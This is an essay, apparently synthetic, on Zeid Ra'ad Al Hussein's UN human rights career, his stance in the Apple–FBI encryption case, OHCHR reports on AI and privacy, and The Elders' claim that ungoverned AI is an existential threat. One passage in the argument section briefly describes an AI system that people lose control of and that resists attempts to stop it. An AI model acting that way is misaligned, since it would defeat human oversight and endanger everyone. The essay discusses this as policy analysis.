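# Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein on artificial intelligence, human rights and existential threats

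## Who Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein is, and what his offices could do

Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein (born 1964) is a Jordanian diplomat who served as United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's chief human rights official, from 2014 to 2018. Since January 2019 he has been a member of The Elders, an independent group of former leaders and rights advocates that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. He has signed statements with the group that list "ungoverned AI" alongside nuclear weapons, pandemics and the climate crisis as existential threats, by which the group means dangers that put all of humanity at risk. The Elders use "ungoverned AI" to mean artificial intelligence that states and companies develop and use without adequate public rules, oversight or international agreement.

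He has a doctorate in history and has spent his career on treaties, courts and peacekeeping, so he comes to AI from outside the field. His own views on AI are also hard to isolate. When he was High Commissioner, his staff wrote reports that were published under his title. The Elders speak as a group, and he signs only some of their statements.

### Career

He joined the UN in 1994 as a civilian political officer with its peacekeeping force in the former Yugoslavia and worked there until 1996. He then moved to Jordan's mission to the UN in New York, first as deputy and then, from 2000 to 2007, as ambassador. Jordan nominated him for UN Secretary-General in 2006, but Ban Ki-moon was chosen. After three years as ambassador to the United States, he returned as ambassador to the UN in 2010, and in January 2014 he held the monthly presidency of the Security Council.

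Much of his reputation comes from his work on the International Criminal Court. Zeid chaired the negotiations that settled the "elements" of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes under the court's founding treaty, meaning the facts a prosecutor must prove for each offence. In September 2002 the member states elected him first president of their Assembly, the body that governs the court. Over the next three years, according to The Elders' profile *Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein*, he oversaw the election of the first 18 judges, mediated the choice of the court's president and led the effort to name a prosecutor. He later led the closing stages of the talks on the crime of aggression, in which states had to agree on a definition and on when the court could act on it.

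In 2004 Secretary-General Kofi Annan made him adviser on sexual exploitation and abuse by UN peacekeepers, after allegations of widespread abuse. The strategy he wrote for ending it became known as the Zeid Report. But in April 2015, as High Commissioner, he put Anders Kompass, a director in his own office, on leave after Kompass gave French authorities an internal UN report on the sexual abuse of children by French soldiers in the Central African Republic. The UN's Dispute Tribunal found the suspension unlawful on its face, and the UN reversed it in May.

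Newspapers often call him "Prince", a title he holds as a member of Jordan's Hashemite royal family. He did not use it as High Commissioner.

As of 2026, he is president of the International Peace Institute, a New York research organisation he has led since 2021, and a professor of the practice of law and human rights at the University of Pennsylvania. SNF Nostos' *Zeid Ra’ad Al Hussein*, a biography for a 2026 conference, lists both posts. He remains an active member of The Elders, and SIPRI's *Zeid Ra’ad Al Hussein*, an undated profile from the Stockholm peace research institute, lists him as an adviser to the chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Only one entry in these biographies concerns AI. *Zeid Ra’ad Al Hussein*, from the New York ethics institute Carnegie Council, lists him as a former member of the board of advisers of the council's Artificial Intelligence & Equality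 Initiative (AIEI).

### What a High Commissioner can do

The UN General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights in December 1993, and its resolution, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), sets out the terms. The Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner, with the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once. The Security Council has no vote. The High Commissioner's job includes criticising governments, but the holder works under the direction and authority of the Secretary-General, whom governments choose.

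Nearly every duty in the text involves persuasion or service. The High Commissioner must promote and protect all rights, make recommendations to UN bodies, hold a dialogue with every government, coordinate the UN's rights work and report once a year. A state gets technical help only if it asks. The High Commissioner cannot order a government to change a law or open a prison, or insist on entering a country. In August 2016 Zeid publicly regretted that his office had failed to get access to Kashmir. Its staff monitored the region from a distance instead, and published a report in June 2018.

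The resolution does not expressly give the High Commissioner the power to speak out in public. That practice seems to rest on a broad duty to play "an active role" in removing obstacles to human rights and preventing violations, and each High Commissioner decides how far to take it. Governments that object to such statements can cite the requirement that the High Commissioner respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states, but the same sentence of the resolution describes the protection of all human rights as "a legitimate concern of the international community". The mandate is general enough to cover new technology without being updated, so Zeid needed no new authority to take up encryption and data during his term.

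The main political body for human rights is the Human Rights Council, made up of 47 states that the General Assembly elects. In 2006 it replaced the Commission on Human Rights, the body mentioned in the 1993 resolution. The High Commissioner reports to the Council but has no vote there and cannot direct it. The Office of the High Commissioner (OHCHR), the staff in Geneva, supports the Council's work. The Council's member states can ask OHCHR for a study, which is how some of the office's work on digital privacy began. They also decide whether to open an investigation, so Zeid could only press for an international investigation of the war in Yemen. In October 2016 he publicly blamed the Council's inaction for contributing to a climate of impunity.

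Such criticism rests on texts that states have already accepted. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, lists basic rights, including life, liberty, privacy, free expression and education. Because it is a declaration and not a treaty, voting for it did not by itself legally bind a state. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the Assembly adopted in 1966 and which took effect ten years later, made some of these rights treaty law, including privacy in article 17. A state that joins the covenant must uphold the rights in it for everyone under its jurisdiction and account for its conduct to a committee of independent experts. It may restrict some of the rights, but only on conditions that the law sets.

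By contrast, a company or ministry that publishes ethical guidelines for AI chooses the wording, can rewrite it next year, and owes nobody a remedy for falling short. The ICCPR has limits too. No police force stands behind it, states break it often, and companies are not parties to it, which matters because private firms build most AI. Still, because the covenant is legally binding, a critic of a government that has joined it doesn't have to argue that privacy is worth having, only that the government has not kept to what it signed. Zeid puts great weight on this legal duty. The Elders' profile of him includes his remark that "Ultimately, it is the law that will safeguard our societies", by which he meant binding human rights law.

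### Why he served one term

According to The National's *Former UN rights chief Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein to continue his battle*, Zeid saw himself as UN rights chief as an "ambassador of human rights" who stepped in for victims when their own governments failed them, not as a bureaucrat who records abuses. He condemned the Islamic State group and the Syrian government, called the Myanmar army's treatment of the Rohingya a textbook case of ethnic cleansing, and criticised Israel's policies, the European Union's handling of migration and the UN's own failures. He also criticised elected Western leaders by name, including Donald Trump and Hungary's Viktor Orbán.

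Governments objected to Zeid's criticism. After he warned in 2016 that a Trump presidency would be dangerous, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vitaly Churkin, complained that he was overstepping his limits. When Zeid suggested investigating the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, over killings Duterte had described committing, a spokesman replied that Jordan's leader, unlike Duterte, was unelected. The National also reported friction between Zeid and Jordan's leadership, which had close alliances with some of those he criticized.

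On 20 December 2017 he told his staff by email that he would not seek a second term. DW's *UN human rights chief to leave after one term* (2017) reports his explanation that, "in the current geopolitical context", seeking one "might involve bending a knee in supplication" and muting his advocacy. Days earlier he had told the news agency AFP that he rejected "wheeling and dealing" for the job, according to The Times of Israel's *Refusing to ‘bend a knee,’ UN human rights czar says he’ll leave*.

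A less heroic reading is that he withdrew from a contest he expected to lose. DW noted doubts about his support among the five permanent members of the Security Council, and The National wrote that he knew he lacked the backing of all five. I see no real conflict between the two accounts, since lacking that backing would have made the bargaining necessary.

The Security Council's five permanent members can veto the choice of Secretary-General, though not of High Commissioner. António Guterres, who would have had to nominate Zeid again, was then in the first year of his own first term as Secretary-General, which probably explains why the five mattered so much. Guterres's own position is less clear. DW reported that he had spoken in support of Zeid, while The Times of Israel wrote that he had reportedly put Zeid under pressure.

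A later case suggests that great-power hostility need not prevent a second term. *A Divided Vote for the UN's Human Rights Chief* (King, 2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 the General Assembly gave the current High Commissioner, Volker Türk, a second term with only ten states against. The ten included the United States, Russia and Israel, all of which Türk had criticised. Zeid may have been too pessimistic, or the politics of 2017 may have been worse, but nobody tested his chances. Türk's critics fault him for saying too little about China and for not calling Israel's actions in Gaza genocide. Outsiders can't tell whether that restraint won him any votes, but it is the kind of trade that Zeid said he feared.

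### The Elders

Four months after leaving the UN, Zeid joined The Elders along with two former presidents, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. His statement in The Elders' announcement, *Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, Juan Manuel Santos and Zeid Raad Al Hussein join*, was about poor leadership, injustice and oppression, and did not mention technology.

The group has eleven active members, according to The Elders' *Annual Review 2025* (2026). Santos is now the chair. Most of the others once led governments or large international bodies, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who was also High Commissioner before Zeid, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. The exceptions include Denis Mukwege, a Congolese gynaecologist and Nobel laureate, and Hina Jilani, a Pakistani human rights defender. Members cannot hold public office, and the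 existing board chooses new members.

The Elders is legally an English charity, and its members are its unpaid trustees. It is small, with an income of £3.6 million and an average of 21 employees in 2025. Foundations and wealthy individuals provide much of the money, and donors such as Virgin Unite, the Skoll Foundation and the Dutch Postcode Lottery have representatives on an advisory council. The full board meets twice a year. An executive committee, which does not include Zeid, oversees the organisation between meetings.

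That arrangement matters to anyone trying to work out his personal views. Some statements come from the whole group, such as the call in October 2025, after a board meeting, for Israel to release the Palestinian leader Marwan Barghouti. Others come from particular members. Zeid and Gro Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, co-wrote a newspaper article on pandemics in May 2025, and Clark is the only Elder named in the review as a signatory of a warning about AI-enabled biological weapons. Open letters, like the one on existential threats in 2024, list their signatories. The review contains no rule on how many members must approve a text before it is issued in the group's name, so an unsigned statement is good evidence of The Elders' position but weaker evidence of his.

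The Elders added AI to their programme late. Their strategy for 2023 to 2027 listed the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons as the existential threats to work on, with conflict as a fourth area. In 2024 they spent about £1.1 million on a one-year project on existential threats. Four members, not including Zeid, discussed the strategy at a preparatory meeting in Morocco in July 2025. That October the board decided to add a full programme on AI and left its objectives to the first board meeting of 2026. As a trustee, Zeid shares responsibility for the board's decisions.

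Former officials can certainly gain access to diplomatic meetings, but their effect on policy is much harder to establish. In July 2025 Zeid, Santos and Robinson addressed a UN conference on a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine, and were the only speakers who did not represent a member or observer state. Around the time of the conference, Britain, France and Canada announced that they intended to recognise a Palestinian state, a month after The Elders had urged their leaders to act in an open letter. The Elders' annual review credits the letter with adding to the political momentum, but many governments and campaigners were pushing for the same outcome, and The Elders have a reason to present their work favourably in a review that donors will read.

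Alistair Fernie, the group's chief executive, reports often hearing in 2025 that moral authority does not work on leaders who have no respect for it, and also that the world needs the Elders' moral voice more than ever. "There is truth to both", Fernie writes. The first comment is more worrying for AI, because a former official has no vote in a parliament, no seat in a treaty negotiation and no say over what a company builds, and depends entirely on whether people who have them will listen.

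## Privacy, encryption and AI during his term as UN rights chief

Zeid's work on technology as High Commissioner was mostly about privacy, with AI appearing as a newer and more powerful way for governments and companies to use personal data. In 2016, he took a side in a dispute over a locked iPhone, relying on the same legal test that his office later applied to AI.

### The Apple–FBI dispute

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife attacked the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino, California. They killed 14 people and seriously injured 22, according to UN News' *Authorities in Apple-FBI case 'risk unlocking Pandora's Box'*. The FBI had a warrant to search the iPhone issued to Farook by his employer, San Bernardino County, but agents did not have the passcode. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple handed over what Farook had backed up to its servers.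 His last backup was on 19 October, which left a gap of about seven weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI director on Apple clash* (2016).

Within a day of the attack, the FBI asked the county to reset the phone's cloud account, which stopped the phone from making another backup that agents could have read. Fortune (2016) reported that James Comey, the FBI's director, admitted to Congress that this was a mistake.

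On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge at the US District Court for the Central District of California, ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the phone. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to write software that would disable the erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, and remove any delay that the phone's software added between guesses. A computer could then run through the possible passcodes, so Apple did not have to break the encryption itself. The new software had to work on that phone only, and Apple could keep the phone in its own building while the FBI worked remotely.

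Apple asked the court to cancel the order. On 4 March, while the case was still open, Zeid issued a statement, which appears in full in Intellectual Property Watch's *Apple-FBI Case Has “Serious Global Ramifications,” UN Human Rights Chief Says* (2016). He said the FBI deserved everyone's full support in investigating the killings, but that it had many other ways to find out whether the killers had accomplices. He worried mainly about the precedent an FBI win would set, arguing that Apple and other big technology companies might then be unable to protect their customers' privacy anywhere in the world. He called this "potentially a gift to authoritarian regimes", and said other states had already tried to force companies such as Google and BlackBerry to expose their customers to mass surveillance.

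He feared that criminals would target the financial and health data on phones. But he put more weight on the danger to journalists, whistle-blowers, human rights defenders and dissidents, who use encryption to protect themselves from their own governments. Without it, he said, lives may be in danger. The United Nations' *GENEVA / ZEID APPLE* shows him delivering parts of the statement on camera, so it is more clearly his own than a report that his staff wrote. The spoken version is slightly stronger, because he said the precedent "would" make it impossible for companies to protect privacy, while the written text uses "may".

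Six days later, the US Attorney for the Central District of California set out the opposing case in *Government’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016). Prosecutors called the order modest because it covered a single phone and, by Apple's own estimate, might take as few as six of its 100,000 employees as little as two weeks. The county owned the phone and had agreed to the search, and Farook, who was dead, had accepted searches in his employment agreement. The prosecutors argued that Apple had deliberately designed phones that the government could not search even with a warrant, and now wanted a marketing decision to override a court. In *We Could Not Look the Survivors in the Eye*, Comey (2016) denied that the FBI wanted to set a precedent and said it owed the victims a thorough investigation.

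The court never ruled on these arguments. Prosecutors reported on 28 March that the FBI had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018). The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) then cancelled the earlier order. An outside vendor had found a way in. The phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed by poor FBI* (2018).

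### Legality, necessity and proportionality

Zeid described the case as "an issue of proportionality", a term from human rights law. The full test is in OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018), a report with the UN number A/HRC/39/29. Article 17 of the ICCPR forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and UN rights bodies have read those words as a series of conditions. A state that wants to interfere must meet all of them:

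1. A law allows the interference and specifies in detail the circumstances in which it may happen.
2. The interference serves a legitimate purpose.
3. It is necessary for that purpose, and no less intrusive option is available.
4. It is in proportion to the purpose.
5. It does not make the essence of the right meaningless.

The report came out two years after the dispute, but the office had already explained these principles in 2014, and the ICCPR had bound the United States since 1992. Two days before Zeid's statement, David Kaye, an independent expert on free expression appointed by the Human Rights Council, raised similar questions with Judge Pym in a letter on OHCHR letterhead (OHCHR, 2016). Kaye relied on article 19, which protects expression, but its conditions are similar. The prosecutors cited no treaty in their brief, so their side of the test has to come from their arguments under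 American law.

They argued that if the phone's owner consents and its user is dead, the search invades nobody's privacy, so there is nothing to test against even the first condition. That argument works if only Farook's phone matters. Zeid was considering everyone else's phones too, and much of the disagreement comes from this choice of which phones to consider.

On legality, the government had a search warrant and the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Prosecutors said that Congress had deliberately made the Act broad to deal with new problems, and that an appeals court had already allowed judges to order a company to program a computer. Breadth is a weakness under the UN test, however, because the law is supposed to specify the circumstances in detail. Kaye made this point in his letter, describing the Act as a catch-all that long predates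 digital communications. American judges also disagreed, and Zeid noted that a magistrate in New York had just rejected a similar request in a drugs case.

Nobody disputed the purpose, but the government found necessity harder to show. According to Elmer-DeWitt (2016), it told the court more than a dozen times that it could open the phone only with Apple's help. Kaye doubted this and asked whether it had sought other agencies' expertise. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the inspector general later found that the FBI unit concerned did lack the capability when officials testified to Congress. But the claim that the FBI had exhausted every avenue before going to court was "not borne out by the facts", according to Axios' *DOJ* (2018). Amy Hess, then a senior FBI official, said the bureau had seen the phone as the "poster child case" for winning access to encrypted devices,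 the Los Angeles Times reported. The head of the bureau's cryptographic unit was frustrated when a vendor's solution ended the case against Apple.

So the order probably failed the necessity condition, though the vendor's method was not obviously less intrusive. In 2018 OHCHR pointed out that government hacking relies on flaws in technology and so adds to security threats for millions of users. A government that buys a way into a phone has a reason to keep the flaw secret, which leaves other owners of the same model exposed.

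Zeid based his argument on the condition of proportionality. He weighed a possible gain, which he called "by no means certain", against a risk of crimes all over the world. The government answered that the software would run on one phone and could stay inside Apple. That is a fairly good reply to the fear of a leak, which Apple's general counsel, Bruce Sewell, had raised in Congress. It is a much weaker reply to the concern about precedent, because a company that has written such software once can't easily tell the next court, or the next government, that the job is impossible. But Zeid offered little evidence that an American ruling would change what authoritarian governments did, and the case ended before anyone could find out. His own examples involved states that had made demands without such a ruling.

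The last condition is that a restriction must leave the essence of the right to privacy intact, and a single search of one phone does so. Critics could say the order failed this condition only if they expected it to lead to the end of secure phones in general.

The government's case looks weakest on legality, which depends on the text of a law, and on necessity, which depends on what the FBI had tried. Zeid spent most of his statement on proportionality, where his argument relied on a prediction.

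OHCHR's 2018 report would not have settled the dispute over the order to Apple, because the order fits both something the report allows and something it advises against. OHCHR accepted that a state may compel decryption case by case, with a judge's warrant and due process, but in the same paragraph told states not to make companies help with hacking in ways that affect the security of their own products. On encryption in general, the office agreed with Zeid, concluding that weakening it puts every user at risk and is therefore disproportionate. The report's sentence on who relies on encryption repeats one from his Apple statement almost word for word, which is good evidence that his public position influenced the office's legal one.

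### The Columbia address

Zeid applied the same reasoning more widely in "The State of Human Rights in the World Today", a speech at Columbia University in New York on 14 November 2017 (Columbia University, *Mr. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, 2017). Two students wrote detailed accounts of the speech, Genevieve Zingg (2017) for a human rights blog and Maggie Moran for a campus news site.

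He opened by contrasting Silicon Valley with Libya, both of which he had visited within eight days, according to Moran. He saw clear benefits in digital technology. His staff already used satellite images and encrypted messages to investigate abuses where governments refused them entry. He also said data could help track modern slavery and interrupt human trafficking. Moran's account includes research suggesting that wider internet access could lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

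Zeid said that a government that blocks or removes online content must show that the restriction is necessary, proportionate to the threat and as light as possible. He added that public bodies should supervise such restrictions and that the laws behind them should come from public consultation, which is more than article 17 plainly requires. According to Zingg, he also said that a company that gives a state data in breach of the right to privacy "clearly risks becoming complicit in human rights abuses". He complained that companies harvest data for purposes their users never agreed to. He called for stronger regulation and for practical guidance to help developers understand human rights before they build a product.

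Zeid also raised concerns about fully autonomous weapons, which could decide when to kill someone without human intervention. This is the closest he came in these two accounts to describing AI as a threat to life, and he described a danger to the people such weapons would target.

After leaving the UN, Zeid said in remarks that The Pennsylvania Gazette printed that people who trust the courts where they live might reasonably give up more of their information for the sake of modern life. On that view, the danger of handing over data depends heavily on a person's government and legal system.

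### What his office wrote about AI in 2018

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) produced the 2018 privacy report at the request of the Human Rights Council. OHCHR staff drew on 63 written submissions and held an expert workshop in Geneva that February, which the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at the University of Essex attended. The report is dated 3 August 2018, in the last month of Zeid's term. He was responsible for it as head of the office, but it is mostly unknown which parts he shaped.

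OHCHR warned that big data and AI threatened to let states and companies "analyse, predict and even manipulate people's behaviour to an unprecedented degree". It described how phones, watches and household devices produce data about their owners, often without meaningful consent, and how companies and governments then combine data from many sources. Software infers people's physical and mental characteristics from the combined data and builds profiles, which insurers and banks can use to decide who gets cover or credit. The office considered privacy to be at stake as soon as data is collected, even if nobody ever looks at it, and even if the person was in a public place or had posted the information on social media.

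The office was especially worried about biometric databases, because people can change a stolen password but not their fingerprints or face. Identity theft with biometric data is very hard to remedy, and a government can collect the data for welfare payments and later use it to track people. The office also thought that opaque software for sentencing or predicting reoffending could threaten due process. It had similar concerns about predictive policing, in which police use data to identify likely offenders, because the results may be discriminatory and hard to challenge.

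It recommended that governments use data-heavy systems only when they can show that these are necessary and proportionate. They should have reasonable suspicion about a particular person before putting them under surveillance. An independent body, preferably a court, should approve surveillance in advance, and a separate body should oversee it. These requirements rule out mass surveillance, because nobody can assess necessity and proportionality for each person when the state collects everyone's messages. The state should tell people afterwards that it has watched them, because they cannot seek a remedy for surveillance they don't know about. For automated decisions, where the person affected may be unable to see the data or question the result, OHCHR suggested properly funded expert auditing bodies.

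OHCHR asked companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council had endorsed unanimously. A firm that sells surveillance technology, for example, should assess the likely effects on human rights before each sale and write limits on use into the contract. A company that receives a government demand for data that conflicts with international law should interpret it as narrowly as possible, and one that has contributed to harm should help repair it. Because no treaty backs these responsibilities, the office also wanted states to pass privacy laws covering private firms, with regulators that could investigate and fine them.

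Little of this is about AI as a technology. The office listed the effects of big data and machine learning among the subjects that needed further study.

### The 2021 report on AI

OHCHR published that study, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (A/HRC/48/31), in 2021 under Zeid's successor, Michelle Bachelet. It has the same title as the 2018 report, which it cites for the test, but is about AI throughout. Under it, states should apply each condition of the test to AI. A state should assess whether a system can achieve its aim, how important that aim is, what harm the system will do, and whether a less invasive method would work equally well. It should also consider the surveillance it already carries out, because the combined effect of several measures can be unacceptable even if each is tolerable alone.

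The first of those questions can rule out quite a few systems. OHCHR found no solid scientific basis for software that claims to read emotions from faces. It also cited a review of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks, none of which was fit for clinical use. Another of its examples was a Dutch system that combined data on employment, housing, benefits and health insurance to look for welfare fraud. The authorities had targeted poor and minority neighbourhoods with it, and a court banned it for infringing the right to privacy.

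The office was more willing than in 2018 to conclude that some uses of AI should not happen. It called for bans on applications that cannot comply with human rights law, such as social scoring by governments. It wanted a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as live facial recognition, until the authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. It also wrote that an AI prediction alone should not count as reasonable suspicion. Zeid had left three years earlier and deserves no credit for these proposals, though they build on a test his office had set out.

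OHCHR wrote in 2021 that AI could have "negative, even catastrophic, effects" if deployed without enough regard for human rights. Its examples are of AI systems wrongly marking people as terrorists, refusing them jobs or tracking them through a city. The right to life comes up in a passage on policing and criminal justice. Neither the texts from Zeid's term nor the 2021 report treats AI as a danger to human survival. Zeid signed a statement making that claim only later, with The Elders.

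The test would also have to be extended somewhat to cover such a danger. It works best when a known authority interferes with people's rights for a stated purpose, because a court can then weigh the interference against the purpose. A company that builds a system it cannot control may not have interfered with anyone's privacy before the harm occurs. The state's wider duty to protect people from private companies is more relevant, but in these reports OHCHR developed that duty for personal data and discrimination, and did not say how a government should judge a small chance of a disaster affecting everyone.

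## The claim that ungoverned AI is an existential threat

Zeid first put his name to the claim in 2023, almost certainly on 31 May, when The Elders' board met in Seoul. The Korea Times (2023) photographed several members at a press briefing there on a Wednesday in May, and in their statement they cited a warning that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published on Tuesday 30 May.

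Ten other Elders signed, including Ban Ki-moon, Santos and Robinson, who was then the chair. The Elders accepted that AI could do a lot of good in areas such as health and education, but wrote that "the extraordinary rate of technological progress with AI" was itself an existential threat without "proper global regulation". On this wording, the danger comes from AI developing faster than governments can regulate it, and does not depend on any particular system.

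They said, for example, that "uncontrolled AI" could make an accidental nuclear launch or an engineered pandemic more likely, and that terrorists or governments could misuse it. They separately mentioned threats to democracy, human rights and equal treatment. Robinson compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age in 1945.

The Elders offered thin evidence. They cited chief executives who admitted that nobody fully understood the technology their companies were building, and the Center for AI Safety's warning, in which industry leaders ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that this warning was one sentence long and did not explain what the risks were. The Elders also relied on the industry's word, although they said in the same paragraph that the industry could not be left to regulate itself.

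In *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*, Ernesto Zedillo explained that AI had become far more prominent since the board's previous meeting in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after that meeting.

### The open letter of February 2024

On 15 February 2024, The Elders published an open letter to world leaders with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The subtitle of *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* lists four threats: "the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons, and ungoverned AI". The main text is more cautious about AI. After warning that some of the threats endanger life on earth, The Elders (2024) and their co-authors wrote "We do not yet know how significant" the risks from AI will be.

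Their remedy was "long-view leadership", which they defined as the determination to resolve hard problems rather than just manage them, the wisdom to decide on scientific evidence and reason, and the humility to listen to everyone affected. Such leaders would deal with current concerns and long-term risks together, often against vested interests. The letter also lists five commitments for these leaders: to think beyond the political cycle, to compromise, to respect people's equal dignity and rights, to uphold the international rule of law, and to offer hope. The third and fourth were recurring themes in Zeid's speeches as High Commissioner.

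The signatories asked governments for one thing on each threat:

- **Climate:** agree how to pay for the move to clean energy.
- **Nuclear weapons:** restart arms control talks.
- **Pandemics:** conclude a fair pandemic treaty.
- **AI:** start building the global governance needed to make it "a force for good, not a runaway risk".

Governments agreed in November 2024 on a climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, far less than the $1.3 trillion those countries had sought. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor in place. The World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing pathogens, and the vaccines developed from them, to a later annex.

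The letter came out in the run-up to the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of ministers, generals and diplomats. The National reported that the signatories urged attendees to take up the four threats. The signatories included Wolfgang Ischinger, president of the foundation behind the conference, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former British prime minister Gordon Brown, and Mohamed ElBaradei, who once ran the International Atomic Energy Agency. All 11 serving Elders signed. The National quoted Robinson, Ban and Santos, but not Zeid.

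The letter had more than 130 signatories at launch, and The Elders' *Long-view leadership* later put the number of leaders and experts at over 150, from nearly 60 countries. Members of the public could also sign, and the total had reached 2,672 by September 2026. Other Future of Life Institute campaigns have drawn far more signatures. Its 2023 letter asking for a pause in training the largest AI models has 31,810, and its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has 134,015. Any influence this letter had probably came from its famous signatories.

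### The argument and its premises

The letter covers four very different dangers with a single argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Each threat could harm everyone.
2. The threats cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone.
3. Most leaders prefer short-term fixes.
4. Countries can deal with such threats when they work together.
5. So the world needs leaders who take the long view and cooperate.

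The strength of the first premise depends on what "existential" means. Philosophers who study these risks usually use it to mean human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The Elders define it more broadly, as a risk to all of humanity. COVID-19 fits that definition, though it did not come close to ending the species. AI would also qualify if it could cause a worldwide disaster that most people survived. The sentence about "the very existence of life on earth" makes a much stronger claim, and it's hard to see how any of the four threats could end all life, since even a full nuclear war would leave plenty behind.

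The second premise is true of AI's effects but less true of its source. Every country emits greenhouse gases, while a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most powerful AI systems. Those two governments could therefore do a great deal before the other 190 or so agreed. That makes the problem simpler than climate change in one way, but it also leaves the rest of the world with little to bargain with if either government refuses to act.

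Short-term thinking helps explain inaction on climate change, since acting now hurts today's politicians and mostly benefits their successors. It fits AI less well, because some people in the industry expect a catastrophe within a few years, while today's leaders are still in office. If they are right, competition is the bigger obstacle. A government may understand the danger and still refuse to slow down because it expects its rival to carry on.

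The case for governments cooperating on AI depends little on the risk of extinction. They would have reason to cooperate even if the worst AI could do was help criminals shut down hospitals in several countries at once. The existential claim mainly affects how much priority AI gets, because it puts AI on the same short list of threats as nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear weapons and climate change as comparisons

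Robinson's comparison with 1945 works best as a point about politics. With nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, some people take a risk on behalf of everyone else, and a government that holds back alone worries that others won't do the same.

The evidence for AI as an existential threat differs more sharply from the evidence for nuclear weapons and climate change. Two destroyed cities and more than 2,000 test explosions have shown what nuclear weapons do, so the uncertainty is about whether anyone will use them again. Scientists have measured global warming and understand its cause, and they argue mostly about how far it will go and how much damage it will do. No one has seen AI cause a disaster on a similar scale, and experts still disagree about whether it could. The letter's short list of harm already visible covers the climate, a pandemic and wars in which leaders have openly raised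 nuclear use, but it doesn't include AI.

Nobody can collect a track record of extinctions, so the lack of one isn't a reason to dismiss the claim. But the case for AI as an existential threat therefore depends on how the catastrophe is supposed to happen, and The Elders have been fairly vague about that.

AI could become an existential threat in three main ways. People could misuse it, for example to design a pathogen. It could make war between nuclear powers more likely by giving commanders bad information or too little time. Or people could lose control of a system that pursues its own course and resists attempts to stop it. The examples from 2023 belong to the first two categories. "Uncontrolled AI" could refer to the third, but it could equally mean AI without regulators. In a 2024 statement from The Elders, Robinson said ungoverned AI was an existential risk that could also worsen other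 problems, including nuclear danger and autonomous weapons. The Elders' current programme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives "AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons" as its examples of existential threats.

If those weapons are the main route, AI overlaps heavily with two other threats on the list. Better pandemic defences and fewer warheads on high alert would then reduce the danger from AI as well, whoever governed the technology. Loss of control is different, because a treaty could slow the development of a dangerous system, but engineers would still have to work out how to make it controllable. The programme page describes the crisis in AI governance as a failure of political leadership, "not a technical challenge", which makes sense for misuse and war, but control is also a technical problem.

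### How the wording changed

Zeid also signed The Elders' next joint statement on AI, issued on 21 October 2024, after the UN's Summit of the Future (The Elders, 2024). His name is on neither The Elders' call to governments, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), nor the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

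| Date | Text | How it describes the threat | Zeid signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2023 | First AI statement, The Elders | AI's rate of progress is an existential threat without global regulation | Yes |
| 15 February 2024 | Open letter, The Elders and Future of Life Institute | One of four existential threats, but of unknown significance | Yes |
| 21 October 2024 | Statement after the summit, The Elders | An existential threat "as well as more immediate risks" | Yes |
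| 27 March 2026 | Call to governments, The Elders | Biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic"; no use of "existential" | No |
| 16 July 2026 | Declaration, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | "Ungoverned AI" is among the existential threats | Not named |

In their October 2024 statement, The Elders repeated most of the key sentence from 2023, but they now wanted global governance backed by "meaningful and enforceable regulation" and put present harms in the same sentence as the existential threat. The doubt they had expressed in February was gone, although they cited no new evidence about the danger. The most likely explanation is that the February letter had to suit a much wider group of signatories.

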